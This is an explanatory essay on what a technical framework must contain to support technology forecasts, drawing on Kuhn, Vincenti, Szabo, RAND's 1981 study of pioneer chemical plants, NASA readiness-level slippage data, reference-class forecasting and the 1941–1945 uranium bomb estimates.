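# What a technical framework must contain before it can support forecasts of AI capabilities

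## What is an articulated technical framework, and how can a forecast rest on one?

Technology forecasting means estimating when people will be able to build something they cannot build yet, how well it will work or what it will cost. Governments and firms use these estimates to decide which research to fund and what to prepare for. The basis for these estimates varies greatly. An engineer who has built twenty bridges can give a price and an opening date for the next one. Other forecasts concern machines that nobody yet knows how to build.

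Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew a similar contrast between two hypothetical technologies, brain emulation and artificial intelligence (AI). Emulation would copy the function of a human brain in software by scanning its structure in detail. They thought it had a well-defined goal that extrapolations of current technology might reach, whereas AI had no "clear metric of how far we are from success". The task of emulation was easier to describe. They hypothesized that it would require a complete record of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change state, but not an understanding of how intelligence arises from them. Researchers can count the parts they have scanned, but in 2008 they had no comparable inventory for AI.

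### Six properties

An "articulated framework" is an account of a technical goal that includes a test of success, the parts needed, how inputs relate to results, and what is still unknown. This is a working term, not an established one in the literature, for what emulation seemed to have and AI seemed to lack. Six properties make the definition specific enough to check, and the framework for building an ordinary road bridge has all six.

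| Property | What it consists of | In the case of a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Test of success | A rule, fixed beforehand, for deciding whether a result counts | The deck carries the design load and sags less than a stated amount |
| Breakdown into parts | Pieces that people can build and estimate separately | Foundations, piers, deck and approach roads |
| Known relation from inputs to results | A theory, formula or dependable rule of thumb | Beam theory gives the sag from the load, the span and the stiffness |
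| Measure of distance remaining | A quantity that shows how much is left to do | 300 of 800 metres of deck are in place |
| List of unknowns, with experiments | Open questions, each with a test that would settle it | The soil under one pier may be soft; a borehole will show |
| Data from earlier cases | Records of similar work that somebody finished | Costs and building times of bridges of the same type |

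The claim that these six properties make a goal forecastable is a hypothesis. If it is right, projects with most of the properties should come closer to their estimates than projects with few. Evidence against it would include fully articulated projects that still missed their estimates by wide margins, and accurate forecasts for projects whose parts nobody could have listed. The properties may also differ in importance. For example, earlier cases might account for most of a forecast's accuracy, while a detailed breakdown adds little except confidence.

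### Where the idea comes from

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, used the word "paradigm" for an achievement that combines law, theory, application and instruments and gives a research community its model for further work. A paradigm starts out incomplete. Kuhn compared it to an accepted judicial decision in the common law, calling it "an object for further articulation and specification under new or more stringent conditions".

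One of Kuhn's examples was research on electricity before and after Benjamin Franklin. In the first half of the eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Without a shared account, every fact looked about equally relevant, and researchers tended to collect whatever facts were easiest to get. Franklin's theory let them tell which experiments were worth performing and which would lead to secondary effects, and they designed special equipment for the ones they chose.

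In his chapter *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn compared work under a paradigm to solving a puzzle, which has an assured solution and rules that limit both the acceptable answers and the steps towards them. Coulomb's measurement of electrical attraction was such a puzzle, and several of his contemporaries had predicted the result. Experimenters who had measured the same attraction with a pan balance got results that were neither consistent nor simple, and could not use them to develop a theory. Kuhn wrote that problems such as finding a cure for cancer are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. He likened them to a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes.

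However, knowing that a problem has a solution does not tell us when someone will find it. Kuhn stressed that the way to a result can remain very much in doubt even when the result itself is predictable in detail. For example, eighteenth-century scientists repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. Some suggested changing the law of gravity at small distances, but in 1750 one of them discovered how to apply the existing laws. Although these scientists had an exact theory and observations to test their answers against, they could not measure how much work remained, so nobody in 1740 could have used the theory to predict the year of the solution.

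Walter Vincenti (1990), in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, made a related distinction between normal and radical design, building on the historian Edward Constant's idea of "normal technology". In normal design, engineers know at the outset how the device works and what its customary features are. Before the jet, the designer of an aircraft engine took for granted that it would have pistons and run on a four-stroke petrol cycle, with the cylinders arranged radially if air-cooled and in straight banks if liquid-cooled. The remaining problem, often a demanding one, was to cut weight and fuel consumption or to raise power. The turbojet was a radical design. Its pioneers largely did not know how to arrange the device or even how it would work, and they could not presume they would succeed. They aimed to build something that worked well enough to justify more development.

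A piston-engine designer therefore had the parts, the earlier cases and a measure of progress based on weight and power. The turbojet pioneers had much less on which to base an estimate. Vincenti did not claim that the line between normal and radical design is sharp, and he insisted that normal design can be inventive. According to *Uncertainty*, a unit of an Open University design course, nobody knows how any design will perform until it has been completed, tested and used. Designers reduce this uncertainty with models that predict behaviour and with experience of earlier designs for similar problems, which correspond to two of the six properties.

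Some kinds of practical knowledge also grow much faster than others, and the economist Richard Nelson spent decades studying why. Yaqub (2015) contrasts transport and telecommunications, where change is extremely rapid, with education and crime. He attributes part of the gap to politics and social conditions, and a good deal of it to the uneven growth of knowledge. In *Nature* in 2008, Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, turned this observation into three rules for deciding when a technology can fix a social problem.

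Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises three rules from Sarewitz and Nelson. The technology must embody most of the cause and effect that connects problem to solution, people must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and research is most likely to succeed when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccines do well on all three. In the teaching of reading, Sarewitz and Nelson found no dominant method and no compelling evidence of better results, even over a century. The core need not come from theory. Vaccination began more than two centuries ago with trial and error guided by folk wisdom, and researchers have been improving it since. When a problem does not meet the rules, Sarewitz advised against expecting or advertising that a research programme will solve it in the short or medium term.

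In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta discovered the electric battery without a body of understanding to support his research or a standardised core, and his first results were coincidental. Almudi and colleagues still use the rules to screen technologies. Experts grade a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a function combines the grades into a single score for how promising it is, which is zero if any grade is zero. Volta's battery would presumably have scored very badly before its discovery. Similarly, a framework that is weak on the six properties is a reason to distrust a forecast date, near or far, but not a reason to expect the technology to come late.

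The most demanding version of the idea comes from the computer scientist Nick Szabo's *Falsifiable design* (2007), which starts from patent law. A patent must describe an invention well enough for another engineer to build it without starting a research project. Designs for far-off technologies cannot pass that test, so Szabo proposed a weaker one. The description must be good enough to set up a series of experiments that would lead to a working device if they succeeded, and would show that the design probably cannot work if they failed. The designer must identify the uncertainties and supply tests that would reduce them. Szabo held that without both, nobody should find the proposal credible enough for an important decision. Sandberg and Bostrom quoted this passage in their roadmap and adopted the standard as a guard against "handwaving".

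How much testing a design needs depends on the field. Szabo regarded orbital physics as close to certain, and he thought that scaling up rockets from the small Redstone to the giant Saturn involved relatively little uncertainty. That made the Apollo programme a fairly safe bet well ahead of time, though he considered it unusual. Designs that depend on new materials or chemical reactions become uncertain far sooner. A reader of Szabo's essay added the example of Mars Direct, Robert Zubrin's plan for a crewed Mars mission. Its riskiest-looking step was making fuel on Mars for the return trip, but Zubrin had pointed out that this was very easy to test. An alarming unknown may be easy to resolve, so a list of unknowns is much more useful once somebody has worked out how much work it would take to resolve each one.

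Szabo classed designs that nobody can test yet as entertaining science fiction. In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom were more lenient. They granted that their methods might be relatively weak, but argued that when the stakes are extremely high, people should still apply the best methods they have.

### Three kinds of forecast

In a plan-based forecast, the forecaster lists the steps to a goal, estimates each one and combines the estimates into a date or a cost. This kind of forecast needs the most from a framework. The framework must break the problem into parts so that the forecaster can list the steps, and it must include a test of success so that the forecaster knows where the list ends. The estimate for each step has to come from earlier cases or from a known relation between effort and result. Any step the forecaster overlooks adds nothing to the total, so omissions make the date too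 early and the cost too low. The risk of delay also grows with the number of steps. If a plan has ten necessary steps, each with an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A forecaster who leaves out the list of unknowns will tend to miss both effects.

A trend-based forecast extends a measured series. If a quantity is 10 now and doubles every two years, it will reach 80 in six years, after three doublings. If the present value is *y*₀, the target is *y* and the doubling time is *d*, the wait is *d* × log₂(*y*/*y*₀). This formula doesn't include the parts of a machine or the cause of the growth. A trend may need no theory, only a stable measure, one that means the same thing at 80 as it did at 10, and a record long enough to fit the doubling time. Errors in the fit matter, because if the doubling time is three years instead of two,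 the wait is nine years instead of six.

A theory helps in judging how long a trend will last, because the series alone may show no sign of what will stop it. Predicting when a goal will be reached also requires some reason to think that the goal lies at 80. Someone could correctly project the price of computing for decades without learning how much computing a thinking machine needs. Forecasters can also extend a series along a resource rather than time, as they do with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate an AI model's error to its size, training data or computing power.

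Judgmental forecasts are probabilities or dates that people state after weighing the evidence without a fixed formula. People can make them about almost anything, as long as there is a resolution criterion, a rule precise enough for everyone to agree later on whether the event happened. Having such a rule doesn't give forecasters grounds for their number. In a reply to a comment on his essay, Szabo considered prediction markets, in which people bet on an outcome and the price serves as a probability. He expected them to do well where good information exists but is scattered among many people. If the issue is too uncertain, the price will only reflect the general ignorance, and people have less incentive to bet when the event is far off. Distant technologies tend to have both problems, yet people most often turn to judgment for these technologies because they have no plan or trend to use.

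In practice, most forecasts are mixtures. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap is mainly a plan, but it has one appendix on the growth of computer performance and another that estimates how much computing a brain requires.

### How to score a forecast

One outcome is little evidence of how good a probability was. A forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance may have had the odds exactly right even if the event didn't happen. Forecasters are calibrated if, over many forecasts, their probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur.

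The Brier score puts a number on accuracy. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *pᵢ* is a stated probability and *oᵢ* is the outcome. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. For example, a forecaster might give 90% to a rocket launch this year, 60% to the approval of a drug and 70% to a battery reaching a certain price. The launch and the approval happen, but the battery doesn't reach the price. The squared gaps are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, and their mean is 0.22. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, which is only slightly worse, because the forecaster was confident about the battery and wrong.

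Under this rule, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a person believes that the probability is *p* but states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. The score also improves when a forecaster tells cases apart, which calibration alone does not measure. Suppose three of ten proposed technologies arrive by the deadline. A forecaster who gives 30% to each of the ten is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another gives 90% to the three that arrive and 10% to the seven that do not, and scores 0.01. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, since all of the 90% events happened and none of the 10% events did, but almost anyone would prefer those forecasts.

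Researchers cannot score a forecast for 2040 until 2040, but they can partly avoid the wait with a hindcast, or backtest. They apply a forecasting method to only the data up to some past date, say 2000, and compare its predictions with what followed. This works well for trend methods, because a computer can run the same formula on a shortened series, but poorly for human judgment, because people cannot forget what happened after 2000. Hindsight can still bias the test of a formula if it influences which technologies researchers choose. If they test only technologies famous for decades of steady improvement, they will find steady improvement easy to predict, so a fair hindcast has to include technologies that stalled.

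A reference class is a set of finished cases similar enough to a new one to give a statistical baseline. Someone forecasting when a railway tunnel will open can set aside the list of steps and look at how late forty finished tunnels were. If twenty opened more than a year behind schedule, the forecaster starts with a 50% chance that the new one will too, before considering its particular features. The past delays include the effects of steps that planners forgot, so the baseline corrects for the omissions that make plans too optimistic. It is hard to decide which cases are similar. A forecaster could group the first commercial fusion power station with nuclear plants, large scientific instruments or first-of-a-kind machines in general, and could get a different baseline from each. Sometimes no finished cases are similar enough to be much use, which was roughly the position of Vincenti's turbojet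 pioneers.

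## Which features of a project predict whether its cost and time estimates will hold?

To test the six properties, researchers need finished projects and a record of what the planners knew when they made each estimate. The chemical industry supplied an unusually detailed record at the end of the 1970s. The US government wanted plants that would turn coal and oil shale into liquid fuel, but their estimated cost had risen much faster than inflation for a decade. The Department of Energy paid the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, to find out why.

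RAND started by reviewing the existing literature. In *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979) found the same main sources of error in estimates for weapons, large public works and chemical plants: how fully planners had defined the system when they made the estimate, later changes to the system, and how much new technology it contained. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) then measured such features plant by plant in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*.

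### RAND's study of 44 plants

Thirty-four firms gave RAND confidential data on 44 plants in the United States and Canada, with over 400 items per plant. The plants cost $175 million on average in 1980 dollars. Most were "pioneer" plants, which used some process, equipment or raw material for the first time on a commercial scale, or were much larger than any earlier unit. A few ordinary plants served as a baseline. The firms had 106 usable cost estimates, covering 40 of the plants.

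The study measured accuracy with the estimate ratio, the estimated cost divided by the actual cost. Before calculating it, Merrow and colleagues corrected for events that no estimator could foresee. They converted all figures to 1980 dollars, removed errors in predicted inflation, and took out the cost of strikes, bad weather and regulations introduced after the estimate. They also adjusted for owners' decisions to change a plant's capacity or products. People in the industry often blamed such events for overruns. The researchers had also suspected new regulations, but wrote that they had been "almost completely wrong" about them. Together, the outside events accounted for only about a quarter of the average shortfall.

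The remaining errors depended heavily on when the firm made the estimate.

| Estimate | Range planners usually assumed | Mean ratio | Standard deviation | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0, during research and development | 0.60 to 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 7 |
| Class 1, before the preliminary estimate | 0.70 to 1.30 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 18 |
| Class 2, preliminary, after work to define the project | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 30 |
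| Class 3, budget, with at least 30% of engineering done | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 27 |
| Class 4, definitive, with engineering nearly complete | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 24 |

The average estimate was too low at every stage, and in all five classes it fell below the assumed range. Planners had assumed that an estimate was as likely to be too high as too low. They could not have corrected the early estimates by multiplying them all by the same factor, because the ratios varied too much. Within one standard deviation of the mean, the factor needed to correct a research-stage estimate ranged from about 1.4 to 3.7.

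The steady improvement down the table may partly reflect a change in the mix of plants. The average plant had fewer than three estimates, so the rows for the five stages do not all cover the same plants.

### Explaining the errors

Merrow and colleagues tried eight measures of new technology. The share of a plant's estimated cost that lay in technology nobody had used commercially had the strongest correlation with the ratio of estimated to actual cost, at −0.53. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and −1 or 1 means a perfect one. Plants with more new technology tended to have lower estimates relative to their actual cost.

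Another measure was the share of a plant's heat and mass balance equations that came from data on earlier plants rather than from chemical theory. These equations describe how much energy and material enters and leaves each step of the plant, and engineers need them to size every piece of equipment. This share had a correlation of only +0.28 with the estimate ratio.

These measures overlap, so the researchers used regression, which estimates the effect of each variable while holding the others fixed. Their full equation was:

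Estimate ratio = 1.12196 − 0.00297*N* − 0.02125*I* − 0.01137*C* + 0.00111*V* − *kD*

The last coefficient, *k*, is 0.04011 if the process has already worked at commercial or near-commercial scale, and 0.06361 if it is still in research and development. The variables are:

- *N*, new technology: the percentage of estimated cost in technology without earlier commercial use.
- *I*, impurities: the firm's engineers rate, from 0 to 5, how much trouble they had during development with impurities building up in the process. Impurities can corrode equipment or spoil catalysts, and the remedy is often an extra cleaning unit or a more expensive alloy.
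- *C*, complexity: the number of linked process steps. A plant with more steps gives estimators more to overlook.
- *V*, inclusiveness: the percentage of three items that the estimate covers, namely land, initial stocks and the cost of staff before opening. The researchers suspected that these items mattered less in themselves than as a sign of how detailed the estimate was.
- *D*, project definition: a score from 2 (full) to 8 (none). It adds a rating of how far engineering has progressed to the average of four ratings of what planners know about the site, including its soil and the environmental rules that apply there.

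Two hypothetical plants show how the equation works. One uses a proven process and has a fully defined plan. The other depends on a process still in the laboratory, with 60% of its cost in new technology and hardly any work done on the site.

| Term | Proven process | Effect on ratio | Process in R&D | Effect on ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 1.122 | | 1.122 |
| New technology (*N*) | 0 | 0 | 60 | −0.178 |
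| Impurities (*I*) | 0 | 0 | 4 | −0.085 |
| Complexity (*C*) | 5 | −0.057 | 6 | −0.068 |
| Inclusiveness (*V*) | 50 | +0.056 | 0 | 0 |
| Definition (*D*) | 2 | −0.080 | 7 | −0.445 |
| **Estimate ratio** | | **about 1.04** | | **about 0.35** |

If both plants have an estimate of $100 million, the equation implies an actual cost of about $96 million for the first and $290 million for the second. (An inclusiveness score of 50 is a convenient midpoint. With three items, a real estimate could score 33 or 67, which would give a ratio of 1.02 or 1.06.)

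Poor definition accounts for slightly more than half of the gap between the two plants, and new technology for about a quarter. If the second firm finished its research, surveyed the site and completed the engineering, but changed nothing else, its ratio of estimated to actual cost would rise from 0.35 to 0.71. The plant would still cost about 40% more than its estimate, because most of its technology would still be commercially unproven. A small pilot plant would not remove the effect of the new technology, since the study counted technology as new until somebody had used it commercially.

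Two of the six properties clearly matter here. Project definition is close to the breakdown into parts, and the share of new technology measures how much of the plant lacks data from earlier cases. The study provides little evidence about the test of success, because practically every chemical plant has one, its design capacity.

### How far to trust the equation

The equation accounts for 83% of the variance in the estimate ratio. It comes within 5 percentage points of the true ratio for 47% of the estimates, and within 15 points for 94%. However, Merrow and colleagues chose the variables after trying many alternatives on the same 106 estimates they used to measure the fit, and an equation chosen this way almost always does worse on new cases. Estimates for the same plant probably also share some errors, so the data contain less information than 106 separate projects would.

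The sample has weaknesses too. Firms volunteered and largely chose which plants to report, although RAND asked them not to pick a plant just because it had gone badly or well. All the plants had been completed, so the sample omits projects that owners abandoned when costs rose. The researchers also dropped estimates that managers had sent back as "too high". The reduced figures were usually even further from the actual cost than the originals, so the equation leaves out a common source of optimism.

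Engineers gave some of the ratings in hindsight, and one who remembers a painful project may score it higher for impurities than they would have beforehand. The study also removed the effects of inflation, strikes and new rules from the costs, so anyone who uses the equation to set a budget has to add them back. The researchers advised firms to fit a similar equation to their own past projects instead of relying on these coefficients.

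A second analysis in the study supports the general result using a different measure, how much each of 43 plants produced in the second six months after start-up. Slightly more than half failed to reach 85% of design capacity, the usual minimum goal. The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94%, and the others averaged 66%.

The balance equations mattered much more for output than for cost. The share of equations based on data from earlier plants had a correlation of +0.76 with output, the strongest of any measure of new technology. Engineers without such data calculated the equations from theory, and plants designed that way tended to perform worse. This was a particular problem for plants that processed solids, which had earlier data for only 26% of their equations and averaged 49% of design capacity, compared with 69% and 84% for plants that processed liquids and gases. Merrow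 and colleagues strongly suspected that theories of how solids behave were much more primitive than those for liquids and gases. A known relation from inputs to results therefore seems more useful when people have already checked it at full scale.

### Technology readiness

RAND's data cover cost and output. Most of the evidence on schedules comes from aerospace and defence, where agencies rate new technology by technology readiness level (TRL). A component works in the laboratory at TRL 4, a prototype works in realistic conditions at TRL 6 and in the actual operating environment, such as space, at TRL 7, and the finished system has worked in actual use at TRL 9.

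The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has argued for decades that the Pentagon starts building weapons before their technologies are ready. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) covers 52 weapon programmes. Research and development costs had grown by an average of 34.9% in programmes that began with immature technologies and 4.8% in those that began with mature ones. These averages do not show how much individual programmes varied, or whether the two groups were otherwise alike.

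The Pentagon still starts programmes before their technologies are mature. Its fast-track procedure is supposed to produce a prototype or a fielded weapon within five years. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies when they entered. Of eight programmes now on the fast track, seven still have technologies that need more development. The five-year limit came from policy, not from an estimate of the work, so the procedure is a good example of a deadline set without a technical framework.

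Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, measured schedule delays in 28 NASA programmes. They defined slippage as the extra time a programme took divided by the first estimate of its duration, so a programme estimated at four years that takes six has slipped by 50%. For each programme, they also averaged the readiness of its components, giving more weight to the expensive ones, and rounded the result down.

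| TRL at the start | Mean schedule slippage |
|---|---|
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 19% |
| 8 | 7% |

The researchers fitted a curve to these averages, slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL), with an R² of 0.94. The R² describes only how well a curve with two adjustable numbers fits five averages. Individual programmes varied far more. At every level, including TRL 4, at least one programme finished almost on schedule. A second curve, fitted to the worst slippage at each level, falls from about 210% at TRL 4 to about 20% at TRL 8. Low readiness therefore made the end date later on average and also less certain.

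Dubos and colleagues used the two curves to advise on how much spare time to add. For a programme starting at TRL 6, they calculated that a margin of 43% would leave a 20% chance of finishing late. This assumes that slippage follows a normal distribution, which is symmetric, and they said they had too little data to check. The assumption looks doubtful because their worst-case curve is about two and a half times as high as the average one, while the best case is close to zero, so the longest delays are further from the mean than the shortest ones. A symmetric curve will tend to make the margin too small for the worst cases.

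Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, used the same 28 programmes to re-examine the paper's claims about readiness and schedule risk, its probability distributions and its models. The sample has only about six programmes at each level, which is a reason for caution. The scale is also a ranking, so the step from TRL 4 to 5 may not involve as much work as the step from 7 to 8, yet averaging treats all the steps as equal.

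Dubos and Saleh later wrote in *Spacecraft Technology Portfolio* that technological maturity alone could not explain how much schedules slip, so they also considered the number of instruments on a spacecraft. A spacecraft cannot launch until every instrument is ready, so each extra immature instrument is another chance of delay. In one American missile-warning satellite programme, a single infrared sensor needed 39 modifications to reduce electrical noise. It arrived ten months late and delayed the rest of the programme.

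### Does maturity make estimates accurate, or only mark the easier projects?

All of this evidence is observational. Programmes that use mature technology may also have easier goals, better managers or less demanding customers. If so, a programme that waits for its technology to mature could still overrun just as badly.

In *Best Practices* (1999), GAO followed 23 technologies in commercial products and weapons. Products whose key technologies had reached technology readiness level (TRL) 6 to 8 at launch met their cost, schedule and performance targets or were on course to do so. Those that accepted TRL 5 or lower had significant overruns. But GAO chose the commercial firms for their reputation for developing products quickly, and the successful managers also had more freedom. When a new system for ejecting weapons from a submarine failed to mature, the Navy accepted an existing one. The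 managers of the Comanche helicopter could not do the same, because its requirements demanded advanced sensors even if they weren't ready. The Comanche had both immature technology and inflexible goals, and either could have caused its delays.

However, two results suggest that novelty itself causes some of the problems. RAND found no relation between a plant's size and its output, and only a weak relation between complexity and output, which disappeared after accounting for the number of new steps. If mature technology were only a sign of small and simple projects, size and complexity should have predicted output as well. Engineers can also sometimes trace an overrun to a particular technology. The Army began developing a guided anti-tank munition when its key technologies were at TRL 2 and 3. Costs grew by 88% and the schedule slipped by 62%, and GAO named problems with those technologies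 as a main contributor.

Both explanations are probably partly true. The difference matters more to a manager deciding whether to wait, who needs to know that waiting will help, than to a forecaster, who only needs maturity to correlate with accuracy in future projects as it did in past ones.

Maturity makes an estimate more accurate partly because the hardest work is done before the estimate begins, but forecasters may need to predict that work too. Ford spent ten years bringing voice-activated controls to TRL 8 before it put them in the 1999 Jaguar. Hughes postponed a satellite until its solar cells were ready, which also took over ten years. The product schedules held because they did not include those years. Someone in 1989 who wanted to know when drivers would be able to talk to their cars needed a forecast of the development work that Ford left out of its product schedule. Based on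 the evidence on readiness, such a forecast would have been unreliable, but that evidence provides no better method for making one.

### Reference classes, repetition and modularity

Merrow and colleagues saw no improvement in cost estimates over the roughly 12 years their data covered. One reason was that many firms did not keep or analyse records of their past estimates. Another was that managers tended to find the immediate cause of each bad experience and conclude that it would not happen again. The researchers agreed that the same fault might not recur, but expected something very similar to happen.

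Psychologists call this habit the planning fallacy, a term Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. People predict that a task will go close to the best case, even when they know similar tasks have usually run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted about 34 days on average and took about 55, and only around 30% finished by their predicted date.

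One remedy is to forecast from a reference class of similar past projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, turned this idea into a practical procedure for the British transport ministry in 2004. The forecaster works out the distribution of overruns in the class and adds enough to the new estimate to reach an acceptable level of risk. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) describes its use on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had added about 25% to a base estimate of £255 million, for a total of £320 million. In the reference class of rail projects, adding 40% would have covered the overrun in half of the cases, and adding 57% would have covered it in four-fifths. The line therefore needed about £400 million to have an 80% chance of staying within budget.

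This procedure needs only one of the six properties, data from earlier cases. RAND's equation in a sense refines the procedure by adjusting the baseline for each plant's features. The simpler method is less likely to fit noise, but it depends more on the choice of reference class.

The choice matters because typical overruns differ greatly between types of project. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives average overruns from a database of more than 16,000 projects. These averages exclude inflation and use the estimate at the final decision to build as the baseline.

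| Project type | Mean cost overrun | Share of projects with overruns of 50% or more | Mean overrun in that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% | 97% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |

Almost no typical information technology project has a cost overrun near the mean of 73%. The 18% of projects with large overruns raise the mean so much that the other 82% must have come in slightly under budget on average. Adding 73% to every IT budget would give most projects far too much money and still leave those with large overruns far short.

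The average nuclear plant cost more than twice its estimate, even though the physics of fission is well understood, engineers can list the parts of a reactor, and several hundred have been built. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an articulated framework makes a project predictable. A possible explanation is that earlier plants are less similar than they look, because their designs, sites and safety rules differ. Much of the work also happens on site, in a sequence where one late part delays the rest. By RAND's measures, a plant like that could involve little new science and still have poor project definition.

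Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute much of the difference to modularity. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical factory-made panels that are installed in the same few steps. The crew that mounts the first hundred learns how long the next hundred will take, so the project produces its own data from earlier cases. The number of panels in place is also a reliable measure of the work remaining, since each panel takes about the same amount of work. When a manager at a nuclear site reports that 80% of the work is complete, the remaining 20% may be the most difficult.

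Repetition helps only if people learn from it. Merrow and colleagues expected the second plant of a kind to perform much better than the first only if its designers waited until the first plant was running, had access to what its operators had learned, and resisted adding improvements that brought in new unknowns. If a builder starts five plants at once to save time, all five may perform no better than a first plant would.

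Modularity makes estimates more reliable only if the module already works. Solar developers can forecast the cost of a large farm because a single panel already produces electricity at a known rate. Fusion researchers do not yet have a power-producing unit to copy, so they have to estimate the time and cost of getting the first one to work.

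## How did detailed plans for unprecedented technologies turn out?

Planners have given dates and prices for technologies before anyone had built a working unit, including a uranium bomb in 1941, fusion power in 1976, the sequence of the human genome in 1990 and brain emulation in 2008. The four plans had different combinations of the six properties. They can illustrate the hypothesis about articulated frameworks but cannot test it, because they are famous cases whose outcomes are mostly known already, and someone else could probably find four plans that suggest the opposite.

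A plan can be wrong about the science, the engineering needed to apply it, or how much money will arrive and when. A missed date alone does not show which of these the plan got wrong.

### The uranium bomb

A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, a light isotope that makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium. The *Report by M.A.U.D. Committee on the Use of Uranium for a Bomb*, written by a group of British scientists in July 1941, estimated that 25 lb (11 kg) of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant producing 1 kg a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost about £5 million. Imperial Chemical Industries expected the material for the first bomb to be ready by the end of 1943, if "no major difficulty of an entirely unforeseen character" arose.

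The MAUD Committee recommended separating the uranium by gaseous diffusion. Pumps force a uranium gas through a barrier full of tiny holes, and the lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. Henry Smyth's official history of the American project explains the theory in its chapter *The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*. The rate of diffusion is inversely proportional to the square root of molecular weight. The two kinds of gas molecule weigh 349 and 352 units, so the greatest possible gain from one barrier is:

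√(352/349) ≈ 1.0043

In the best arrangement, half of the gas passes through at each stage, which reduces the gain to about 0.3%. Going from one part in 140 to 99% purity means multiplying the ratio of light to heavy uranium by almost 14,000. With perfect barriers, this would take ln(14,000)/0.003, or about 3,200 stages. Smyth gives a practical figure of roughly 4,000. The first experiment achieved a gain of only 0.14%, and at that rate the plant would have needed about 6,800 stages.

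Physicists could therefore calculate the size of the plant before anyone built it, but they had no theory of how to make the barrier. The barrier needed billions of holes no wider than about 0.01 micron, over many acres of material that a highly corrosive gas would not clog or eat away. The MAUD Committee had judged that the process did not look "unduly difficult" as chemical engineering. Smyth wrote that by 1942 the theory was well worked out, but neither the barriers nor the pumps had proved adequate.

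The Americans began building the diffusion plant, K-25, in June 1943, before they had found a suitable barrier, according to the Department of Energy's *Gaseous Diffusion*. They never had a true pilot plant, because some of the components did not exist yet. According to the Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb*, trouble with the barrier led them to cut K-25 back that summer, so that it would only partly enrich the uranium and a second plant, which used magnets, would finish the enrichment. They eventually needed three plants, each using a different method, to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb.

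The Americans had made their own estimates before construction started. A National Academy of Sciences committee (1941) gave what it called "only the roughest estimates" that November. A year later, the engineer Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the research, updated the government in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). The actual costs below come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

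| Estimate | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 | £5 million (about $20 million) for a separation plant |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | Bombs within three or four years | Up to $100 million for a separation plant, about $30 million for the rest |
| Bush, December 1942 | A "good chance" of producing a bomb a month by mid-1945 | About $400 million for the whole programme |
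| **Outcome** | Uranium bomb used in August 1945 | $1.89 billion by the end of 1945 |

The forecast dates were much more accurate than the forecast costs. The National Academy estimated three to four years, and the actual figure was three years and nine months. Bush's date was only slightly too early, but his total was about a fifth of what the programme cost. He estimated $150 million for the diffusion plant, while the plant that was built, K-25, cost $512 million even though it did less than he intended. The second figure includes some operating costs, so the overrun on construction was somewhat smaller. These cost estimates were considerably worse than RAND's research-stage estimates for chemical plants, which were too low by a factor of two on average.

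The two results are connected because the government spent heavily to meet the planned date. Bush reported that the planners had hoped to narrow four production methods to one or two within six months, but still considered it unsafe to go below three. Building several plants at once cost far more, but it meant no single failure could stop the programme. With a fixed budget, the same engineering problems would probably have delayed the bomb instead.

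The MAUD Committee's date was about 19 months too early, but the committee had assumed an immediate decision to go ahead. The Americans authorised K-25 in January 1943, and the bomb followed 31 months later, compared with the 29 months the committee had allowed. Much of the delay therefore came from the late start, although researchers also used the extra time to work on problems the committee had underestimated.

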